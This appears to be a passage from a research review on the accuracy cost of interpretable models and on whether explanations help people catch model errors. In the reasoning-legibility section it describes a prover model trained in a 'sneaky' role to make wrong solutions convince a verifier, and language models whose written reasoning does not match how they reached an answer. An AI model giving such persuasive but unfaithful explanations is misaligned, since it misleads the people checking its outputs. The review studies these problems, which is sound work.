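Black-box models have meanwhile improved. Boosted trees were long the default for tabular data, but tabular foundation models now predict better on standard benchmarks. Developers train such a model once, on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. A hospital, for example, can then give the model its table of past patients and a new patient's data, and get a prediction without further training. Language models do something similar when they pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt.

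Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) introduced the model that led the TabArena benchmark in September 2026. The model's strongest version beat the best model of any other kind on 96% of TabArena's test splits. Tuned neural networks still did better on very large tables and on some tests that required predictions for later cases or for a group missing from the training data, such as a new hospital.

A win rate doesn't show how large the wins are. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) reports accuracy on four collections of classification datasets. The table gives the accuracy of TabICLv2, a tabular foundation model, and how many percentage points lower the other models scored. CatBoost is a boosted-tree program, and TICL³ is the interpretable method the paper introduces.

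| | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of datasets | 69 | 38 | 181 | 98 |
| TabICLv2 accuracy | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| CatBoost, points behind | 2.3 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| TICL³, points behind | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| EBM, points behind | 3.2 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| Logistic regression, points behind | 10.8 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 5.9 |

The additive model scored 2 points lower than CatBoost on TALENT, less than 1 point lower on CC-18, and level with it on the other two collections. This is close to what Kruschel and colleagues concluded. It scored between 1.4 and 5.1 points lower than TabICLv2. The gap grew because the best black-box model had improved. Newer models have probably widened it further, since TabPFN-3.5 is well ahead of TabICLv2 in the TabArena ratings.

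Losing 1.4 points of accuracy means 14 more errors per 1,000 patients, and losing 5.1 points means 51. Logistic regression would make 59 to 108 more errors than TabICLv2, so a hospital that assumes logistic regression is the only interpretable option will overestimate how much accuracy interpretable models lose.

The losses were larger for regression. On 119 datasets, Eisenberg and colleagues divided each model's typical error by the spread of the outcome, so always guessing the average would score about 1. TabICLv2 scored 0.479, CatBoost 0.537, EBM 0.601 and a linear model 0.702. EBM's error was about 25% larger than TabICLv2's.

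The researchers trained every model on at most 1,600 rows. With so little data, a flexible model trained from scratch has a large estimation error, so CatBoost might have been further ahead of the additive model on full-sized tables.

### Inspecting past cases

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the last stage of a foundation model called TabICL to make it easier to inspect. The modified model, KernelICL, still turns each patient's record into a list of 512 numbers. It then compares the new patient's list with those of past patients, gives more weight to patients whose lists are more similar, and predicts the weighted average of their outcomes. If past patients with 30% of the total weight had complications, the predicted risk is 30%.

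A doctor can check such a prediction by looking up the past patients behind it, but only if there are few enough of them. The researchers measure this by perplexity, which for weights *w*ᵢ that add up to 1 is

perplexity = exp(−Σ *w*ᵢ ln *w*ᵢ)

and can be read as the effective number of past cases behind a prediction. If five patients share the weight equally, the perplexity is 5. If three patients have weights of one half, one quarter and one quarter, it is about 2.8.

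They tested several versions on 55 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and reported average perplexity as a share of all past cases. The last column of the table applies that share to a hospital with 10,000 past patients.

| Model | Accuracy | Past cases to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL (32 predictions averaged) | 83.33% | Cannot be inspected this way |
| KernelICL, smoothly declining weights | 82.87% | About 2,900 |
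| KernelICL, equal weights, number of cases tuned | 82.79% | About 1,200 |
| KernelICL, equal weights, five cases | 81.28% | 5 |
| CatBoost | 81.47% | Cannot be inspected this way |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 80.99% | Cannot be inspected this way |

Miftachov and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as negligible. That is fair for the versions in the second and third rows, but 1,200 patients are too many for a doctor to look up. The version that uses only five cases is about two percentage points less accurate than TabICL, but about as accurate as boosted trees, which were the best black-box models for tabular data until recently.

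The loss in accuracy also varies with the data. When Eisenberg and colleagues tested their own version of KernelICL with 20 past cases, it was 0.8 points behind TabICLv2 on TabArena-Lite but 4.7 points behind on CC-18.

The doctor can see which five patients the model used but not why it treated them as similar, because people can't interpret the 512 numbers. There is some indirect evidence that the matches are sensible. On a diabetes dataset, KernelICL's five nearest patients resembled the new patient most closely in blood glucose and body mass index, the main risk factors. KernelICL was correct for 75.3% of the 154 test patients, compared with 68.8% for a standard method that weighs all measurements equally.

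Eisenberg and colleagues' method, TICL³, gives the doctor a short sum instead of a list of patients. It starts with one linear model for the whole dataset. For each new patient, it uses the foundation model to find up to 400 similar past patients and fits a second linear model to correct the first one's errors on them. Adding the two models gives a single set of weights, which shows how much each measurement contributed to the patient's score. Both linear models are fitted to the foundation model's predictions rather than the real outcomes, so TICL³ is a kind of surrogate for that model.

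The method was only 0.3 to 1.6 points behind TabICLv2, but much of that accuracy depends on a step that nobody can interpret. On ten datasets, the shared linear model alone was right 76.1% of the time, and adding the correction raised this to 89.9%. The sum does not show how the foundation model chose the similar patients. The researchers acknowledge that a measurement with a weight of zero may still have affected that choice. In 43.8% of the real cases they examined, a faster variant of the method gave every measurement a weight of zero, which left the explanation empty.

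Both methods are better described as black-box models with a readable last step than as fully interpretable models. A doctor could not calculate the prediction by hand from the patient's record, as they could with a points score.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the cap on model size, because a stricter cap makes interpretable models appear to lose more accuracy. The 2022 benchmark limited decision trees to seven leaves. Billa and colleagues allowed trees six questions deep, which can have up to 64 leaves. An additive model's size is usually limited only by the number of columns, and one dataset in the KernelICL study has 970.

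Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, present a neural network that they class as fully interpretable because its prediction is a weighted sum of features, most of which a short rule can describe. The network nearly matches the best black-box models on several datasets. But understanding one decision requires going through an average of 19 features on a credit dataset and 115 on a forest dataset.

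Comparing interpretable models with untuned boosted trees can also make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. On TabArena, Prior Labs rates LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, at 1178 with its default settings and 1404 after researchers tuned it and combined several versions. The ratings work like those in chess, so the improved version should beat the default one almost four times out of five. Kruschel and colleagues tuned their models extensively, while Koike left most of the competing models at their default settings.

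The choice of datasets can matter even more. Eisenberg and colleagues found EBM 1.5 points behind TabICLv2 on TabArena-Lite and 5.1 points behind on TALENT, with the same limit on training rows. TabArena's curators chose 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), and a different choice could have produced a different average. The 2022 benchmark included simulated data, which Billa and colleagues excluded because such data often follow an exact equation and favor whichever model suits it. Nine of the 55 datasets in the KernelICL study are about exchange rates, so they make up about a sixth of the average.

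An average can also hide a few large losses. Elhadri and colleagues tested logistic regression and decision trees against three black-box models on seven datasets. The table shows the best F1 score from each group of models, averaged over the outcome categories.

| Dataset | Best black-box model | Better of tree and logistic regression | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.015 |
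| Bank customers leaving | 0.751 | 0.735 | 0.016 |
| Income | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.028 |
| Spam | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.036 |
| Car ratings | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.042 |
| Forest type | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.098 |
| Hand gestures | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.190 |

The average gap is 0.061, but five of the seven datasets have a smaller gap, and the gap for hand gestures is three times the average. Reporting only the average would overstate the loss for a bank predicting credit risk and badly understate it for an engineer working on gestures. Trying only one kind of interpretable model would also be misleading. On the car ratings, the tree scored 0.932 and logistic regression only 0.358.

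The hospital therefore needs to measure its own accuracy loss rather than infer it from a published average. It can do this by fitting an additive model, a small tree and a strong black-box model to its own records, then comparing their accuracy on patients whose records it didn't use for fitting.

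## What does interpretability cost in image models and language models?

Points scores, small trees and additive models work on tables because each column already means something, but images and text have no such columns. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) observes that a hospital could swap any two columns of its table without losing information, whereas the meaning of pixels and words depends on their arrangement. A word means more on its own than a pixel does, but a model that scores each word separately still counts the "good" in "not good" as positive. *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025) compared models that infer a rating from a written review and found that performance generally rose as interpretability fell, with some exceptions.

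A neural network handles such inputs by learning its own features. In an image model, early layers typically detect edges, and later layers combine them into shapes such as the outline of a bone. People can rarely identify these features by examining one neuron at a time. Training pushes a network to represent more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition, so single neurons take part in several unrelated features. With two neurons, for example, a network could represent cats by activating the first, invoices by activating the second and thunderstorms by activating both. Someone studying only the first neuron would see it respond to cats and thunderstorms.

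Developers who want readable features therefore have to impose them on the model. Image tasks also contain little noise, so Rudin's argument gives less reason to expect that developers can do this without losing accuracy.

### Predicting named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts from an image, and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. If *x* is the image, the prediction is

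*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

where *g* turns the image into ten scores for signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and *f* turns the ten scores into a grade. To train *g*, the researchers needed X-rays on which radiologists had already rated all ten signs.

A radiologist can read the ten scores. If she sees that a flaw in the image was scored as a bone spur, she can correct that score and get a new grade. She can't see how *g* found a bone spur in the pixels, because *g* is an ordinary deep network. In the X-ray model, *f* was also a neural network, though a small one. In a second model, which identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes such as wing color, *f* was a weighted sum, so a birdwatcher could look up how much black wings counted toward "crow".

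Koh and colleagues trained the two steps in three ways and compared the results with those of a similar network that had no concepts to learn.

| Training method | X-rays: root-mean-square error | Birds: share identified wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| *f* learns from the true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| *f* learns from the concepts that *g* predicts | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| *f* and *g* learn together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
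| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not increase errors on the X-rays. Radiologists assess the same signs when they assign the grade, so the ten scores contain most of the information *f* needs to predict it. On the bird photographs, the bottleneck added between 24 and 68 errors per 1,000.

Leaving a concept off the list raises the approximation error because it makes some mistakes unavoidable. If two species matched on all 112 listed attributes and differed only in leg length, correct concept scores would be the same for both, so *f* could only guess between them.

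The scores themselves can carry some of the missing information. If one black-winged bird scores 0.6 for black wings and another scores 0.9, the difference may reflect something other than the wings. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) rounded every score to yes or no on the same collection of birds, and the accuracy of a plain bottleneck fell substantially. This suggests that the scores carried extra information but doesn't prove it, because rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty about whether the wings are black.

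Many developers recover the lost accuracy with a side channel, a set of extra neurons that carry information past the concepts. The 2024 study tested such models on artificial images whose concepts revealed nothing about the answer. The models did as well as an ordinary network, apparently by giving the concepts little weight. A person reading the concept scores would then learn nothing about the prediction. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) rejects side channels because they hide part of the prediction. It instead has *f* learn from a black-box "teacher" model, much as a surrogate model does.

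*Concepts from Representations* (2026) draws its concepts from a trained image model instead of a fixed list from experts. Average accuracy on three image collections rose with the number of concepts and leveled off near 300, though 50 gave reasonable results. The shorter list is more practical for a doctor, who could read 50 scores for every patient but hardly 300.

*AnyBottle* (2026) keeps the list short by selecting concepts automatically. It matched its black-box teacher on most of six image collections, came within two percentage points on dogs and skin lesions, and beat the teacher on flowers. The losses are smaller than those on birds in 2020, but nobody labeled these concepts by hand. A specialist would first have to check that the name of an automatically chosen concept fits, whereas "bone spur" in the X-ray model had the same meaning as in the radiologists' ratings of the images.

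### Networks with few connections

Even a perfect concept bottleneck leaves most of the network unexplained. A more ambitious approach is to remove most of the network's connections so that people can trace all of it. In an ordinary, or dense, network, a neuron may be connected to thousands of others, so anyone tracing an output backward soon has to consider nearly the whole network.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. A model's weights are numbers that set the strength of its connections. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

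They then looked for circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out particular tasks. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, and the circuit for it has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark. The model could still do the tasks when the researchers froze everything outside the relevant circuits at its average value, but it failed when they disabled only those circuits.

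Understanding a circuit can also help predict a model's errors. The circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the list incorrectly. The model made this error, as did dense models of similar ability.

The comparison model was a dense network with the same loss, meaning that it predicted the next piece of code equally well. Its circuits were about 16 times larger, but the sparse model needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing for training and use to match its loss. In a network of fixed total size, removing more weights made circuits smaller and predictions worse. Enlarging the network improved both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The readers were specialists, who spent about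 a day on each of three circuits they had chosen because they seemed simple.

A small circuit may still misrepresent the model. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on three language tasks and again found smaller circuits in sparse models, clearly on two tasks and less so on the third. He also used the same search to look for a circuit that performs an absurd task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of predicting "he" or "she". The search can therefore produce behavior that the full model never had by deleting the right parts.

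In another test, Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that mentioned two people of opposite sex. The full model was also right 81% of the time when both people had the same sex, but many of the circuits were nearly always wrong on those sentences. Drori attributes this to the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing tasks. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. The rules were reliable for 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model. In a matched pair of models trained on simple stories, they were reliable for 9.6%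 of the weights in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still lack a short description. Even a successful rule describes only where a weight matters and doesn't explain what it does there.

Limiting the number of active neurons may reduce performance less than limiting the number of connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block be active at a time. A language model described each of 100 neurons from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to guess which new passages would activate it. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% by chance.

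The price was width. The dense model needed only 1,024 neurons per block, an eighth as many. Across 35 models, the researchers found that loss roughly followed

loss = 1.696 × *M*^−0.038 × *K*^−0.015

where *M* is the relative width of the block and *K* is the number of neurons that may be active. By this formula, cutting *K* from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the block 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. Nobody knows yet whether the formula holds for models that do more than tell children's stories.

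In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) replaced ordinary neurons with units that compute "A and B" or "A and not B". The model performed as well as a conventional one. In its main processing blocks, 78% of the inputs to these units were clear detectors that switched on or off depending on the text, but only about half could be matched to a category of words. Abstract concepts were the hardest to name.

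### Reasoning that a reader can check

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This often makes the answer more accurate, but people may not be able to follow the reasoning. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

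The researchers then tried a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. For each problem, the prover is given a helpful or a sneaky role. In the helpful role, it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for incorrect ones that convince it. In the next round, a new verifier also trains on these solutions, which makes it harder to fool.

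After several rounds of training, people could check the model's helpful solutions about as well as the ones it wrote before this training, and the model had become much more accurate. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give accuracies of 60% for the legible model and 80% for the model trained only for correct answers, which means the legible model made twice as many errors.

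Kim and Lee avoided the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. They trained one, the solver, only to get correct answers. The other, the translator, rewrites each solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. A single model that they trained with a version of the original game reached only 22.3%, though they acknowledge that it might have done better if it could reason before writing its solution. They also didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check.

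Both studies produce a readable argument for the answer. A reader can use it to judge whether the answer is right, but it does not necessarily describe how the model found the answer. The translator's text is a post-hoc explanation by design, since a different model solved the problem. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, warn that a model's own written reasoning can also be plausible without being tied to the computation behind the answer. For example, a model might find the answer to a math problem in the margin of a worksheet, adopt it, and write a valid derivation. A teacher could check every line and confirm the answer without learning where it came from. That may not matter for school math, but it matters more if a bank's model writes that it refused a loan because of the applicant's income when the decision was based on the address.

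The measured trade-off also depends on the intended reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some researchers ask people whether they can follow the reasoning, while others ask a capable AI model to judge. A capable judge may fill in missing steps that a weaker reader could not. Earlier studies found that shorter reasoning gives worse results, so asking for less text does not solve the problem.

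### Is the cost shrinking?

The published accuracy losses have become smaller. The gap on birds was 2.4 to 6.8 points in 2020, and the gap on *AnyBottle*'s six collections is at most about two points. The gap for legible math solutions fell from about 20 points to 0.1. However, the newer studies used different data and models, and they obtained the smaller losses with concepts no expert had labeled and solutions no person had tried to check.

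Sparse networks have improved less. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge, and sparse training as needing substantially more computing than ordinary training. Some researchers now avoid the computing needed to train a sparse model from scratch by starting with existing models. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reduces the number of links between words in a trained model, and *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits a trained model's weights into sparse pieces.

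The largest test of built-in interpretability is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen and colleagues gave it a concept bottleneck with a library of more than 33,000 named concepts. The score for each possible next word is the sum of contributions from at most 32 named concepts, at most 128 unnamed concepts that the model learned, and a remainder that nobody can interpret. Named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions. The researchers kept the remainder, which acts as a side channel, because the model lost too much ability without it. Even the part of a score that comes from concepts is often hard to explain, because many of those concepts have no name.

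To test whether the penalty grows with model size, the researchers trained smaller models with and without the concepts, using amounts of computing that varied a thousandfold. They concluded that the concepts impose a small, fixed penalty. This conclusion is less secure because the concept library takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million, compared with 4% in Steerling. The researchers acknowledge that the library holds back the smallest models most, which makes models with concepts appear to improve faster with size than they really do.

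Steerling's developers compared the full-size model with other developers' models, not with a version of Steerling that lacked concepts. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and early 2025, averaged from 48.2% to 67.3%, but were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. After being trained to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6% on a second set of benchmarks, 22 points below the best competing model. Less training could explain much of this gap, and so could the concepts. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with a version without concepts, trained on the same data with the same amount of computing.

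## Do explanations help people catch a model's errors?

People use explanations to catch errors at two stages. Before a hospital starts using a model, developers and doctors can search it for faults that would affect many patients. Once the model is in use, a doctor has to judge whether its output for one patient is right. Explanations have helped more with finding faults than with judging single outputs.

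### Finding a fault before the model is used

The best-known example appears in Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tested a less accurate program that learned simple, readable rules from the data. One of these rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

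Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recounts that when the team asked doctors about the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, they thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The records therefore showed the risk for asthma patients who received intensive care, but a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know the risk for patients who stay at home.

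An accuracy test would not have revealed this fault, because the patients in the test had received the same care as those in the training data. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care and 20% would die without it. A model that predicts a 5% risk for them matches the test data exactly, and correcting the figure to 20% would make the model look less accurate. The error would become apparent only after the hospital had used the predictions to send asthma patients home.

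The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else was wrong. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The project therefore went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but correcting it only required changing one weight.

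Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with pairwise interactions to 14,199 patients from one of the original datasets. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so the readable model was no less accurate on these data. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original project had not noticed the last two patterns, and the researchers suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains them as well.

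Whether such a pattern is a fault depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) considers the unedited pneumonia model a good one for health insurers, who presumably want to know what happens to patients under the care they normally get. It needs repair only if a hospital uses it to decide on treatment. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths in intensive care in which a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. This predictor may work well until the hospital's visiting habits change.

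Someone also has to recognize that the pattern is wrong. Asthma was an easy case because it is a single yes-or-no input, and its effect was the opposite of what doctors expected. The age curve in the same model is harder to judge. Risk jumps at 67 and again at 86, and Caruana and colleagues wondered whether retirement explains the first jump and a change in how doctors treat the very old explains the second. They could not rule out that the second jump was an artifact of the model.

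The irregular curves Koike complained about make errors harder to catch. If a curve has a dozen small peaks, a doctor cannot tell which ones to question, and a contour plot for a pair of inputs is even harder to interpret. Large models are also difficult to inspect. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, for hospital readmissions, with more than 4,000 terms, but presented only the six largest contributions to risk for each of three patients. Such an inspection could easily miss a harmful pattern that affected only a few other patients.

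### Do people understand readable models?

A doctor must understand a readable model before using it to judge a single output. Researchers often assume that people understand such models, but *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) measured that understanding in two surveys of 168 people each. One survey showed people who worked in education models that predicted whether a student would fail. The other showed people who worked in real estate models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000.

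Each participant saw one interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one black-box model (a random forest). Some saw the forest with explanations from SHAP, a popular post-hoc method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Participants had to predict the model's output for a particular student or house and name the input that most influenced the model's predictions overall.

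Participants did no better with the interpretable models on either task, and they rated those models as more confusing. In the housing survey, people who saw the decision tree disagreed about which input was most important. Thirty chose the living area, 24 the size of the house above ground, and 20 the grade of the house. Of the 88 people who saw the forest with SHAP, 75 chose the grade. Bell and colleagues found that people tended to pick the input at the top of the tree or at the end of a branch, although the instructions gave the importance of each input.

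The comparison favored the black-box model because every participant received an overview of which inputs mattered most, so even the forest without SHAP came with some explanation. Some people also misread the question about the most important input and answered it for the one student or house they were shown. The surveys still show that a tree diagram is not self-explanatory, even to people who work in the field, but they did not test whether anyone could spot a wrong prediction.

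### Noticing mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people, that directly tested whether explanations help people catch a model's errors. Participants estimated the prices of New York City apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

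The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, which suggests that they understood it. Yet people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the prediction. A repeat of the experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the national median had the same result.

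To find out why, the researchers had 1,000 new participants estimate every price before seeing the model, and the formula no longer did any harm. In a final experiment with 800 people, the formula did harm again, except among those who also saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers attribute the harm to information overload, as people busy with the numbers in the formula overlooked the apartment's odd layout.

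Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen, may have contributed. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's price before giving their own. Those who knew the formula guessed accurately, so they had a high number in mind when they gave their own price. But the final experiment omitted this guess and showing the formula still did harm, so anchoring cannot be the whole explanation.

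The researchers had found the flaw by reading the formula themselves. They saw the large weight on bathrooms and chose the unusual apartments to exploit it. The same few numbers helped people who were looking for a fault in the model and distracted people who were trying to price an apartment. (The participants were members of the public, and a professional appraiser might have noticed three bathrooms without any prompting.)

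### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can also make people more willing to accept an output, whether or not it is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people for studies where the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Some people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for most reviews and a short argument written by an expert for the logic questions.

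On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, which is complementarity, meaning that the two together did better than either alone. When highlighted words were added as an explanation, people were right 88% of the time. Explanations brought no significant gain on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explanations made no significant difference on average.

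Earlier experiments often reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in those experiments the AI alone would have been more accurate than the people it was helping. When the AI is much more accurate than the person, explanations can improve the person's accuracy just by persuading them to follow the AI more often. The invented doctor in the first section overrode the AI in 170 cases, correctly in 50 and wrongly in 120. Suppose explanations led her to drop half of these overrides at random. She would lose 25 correct decisions and gain 60, raising her accuracy from 78% to 81.5%, though she would be no better at telling a good output from a bad one.

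A study can show whether explanations help people catch a model's errors only if it counts the right and wrong outputs they accept separately. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) points out that earlier studies diagnosed overreliance but offered no formal measure of whether a justification helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

Bansal and colleagues tried to make their explanations less one-sided by also showing the case for the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI's uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting the AI is not enough, because a person who rejects its answer still has to find the right one.

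### Clinicians and a biased model

Regulators have called for explanations partly because they hope clinicians will then notice a model's errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read case descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

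Each participant saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the participants also saw heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

| | Diagnostic accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
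|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval: −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have helped modestly, but they very probably did not undo the full 11.3-point loss.

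The heatmaps did contain evidence of the model's errors. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one that highlights areas outside the lungs, on features of the bones that reveal a patient's age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in that patient, who did not have it. To catch the error, they would have had to ask why a model for pneumonia depended on bones, and then conclude that its output was worthless. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, so many had no reason to be suspicious.

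A post-hoc explanation may not match how the model works, so a heatmap could also have marked areas the model did not use, which would have been even less help. If it had highlighted the lungs while the model was relying on age, clinicians who checked it carefully would have had more reason to trust the output than those who did not. In an early trial of the beer task, Bansal's participants were confused when the highlighted words did not seem to fit the AI's answers. The expert arguments for the logic questions were unrelated to how the AI had chosen its answer, so they could help people judge the answer but not the AI's reasoning.

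### Explanations from language models

A language model's explanation can stay fluent when its answer is wrong. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate economics tasks, with and without a red herring, a detail that points toward a wrong solution. The red herring cut the share of responses whose reasoning matched the reference solution from 57.9% to 45.9%, but left the form and coherence of the explanations intact. A reader who judges reasoning by how orderly it looks would therefore miss the difference.

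In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether a language model's answers were correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. They accepted more answers when they could see the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterward. When they saw the full reasoning, they accepted 64.5% of the answers, and 41.9% of those were wrong. This means they accepted a wrong answer in about 27 of every 100 judgments.

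With a summary of the reasoning, participants accepted 58.5% of the answers, and 43.6% of those were wrong. They had become more reluctant to accept answers but no better at choosing which ones to accept. These error rates also depend on how many wrong answers the researchers included, so they do not show how often people are misled in everyday use.

### When checking is easier than solving

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only if it lets a person verify the answer, and most of these results fit that argument. Highlighted words don't prove that a review is positive, and a heatmap doesn't prove that a patient has pneumonia.

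Fact-checking is more promising, because a reader can compare a claim with its source. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 people judged claims with help from an AI and could open the documents it had used. They overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not they also saw an explanation. People who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who said they relied on it less tended to go to the documents. These self-reports don't establish that the documents made anyone more accurate.

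*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from a controlled experiment and earlier observations of people using a language model. It recommends providing accurate, relevant sources and highlighting places where a response contradicts itself. A contradiction is easy to check because the reader needs only the response, not the correct answer.

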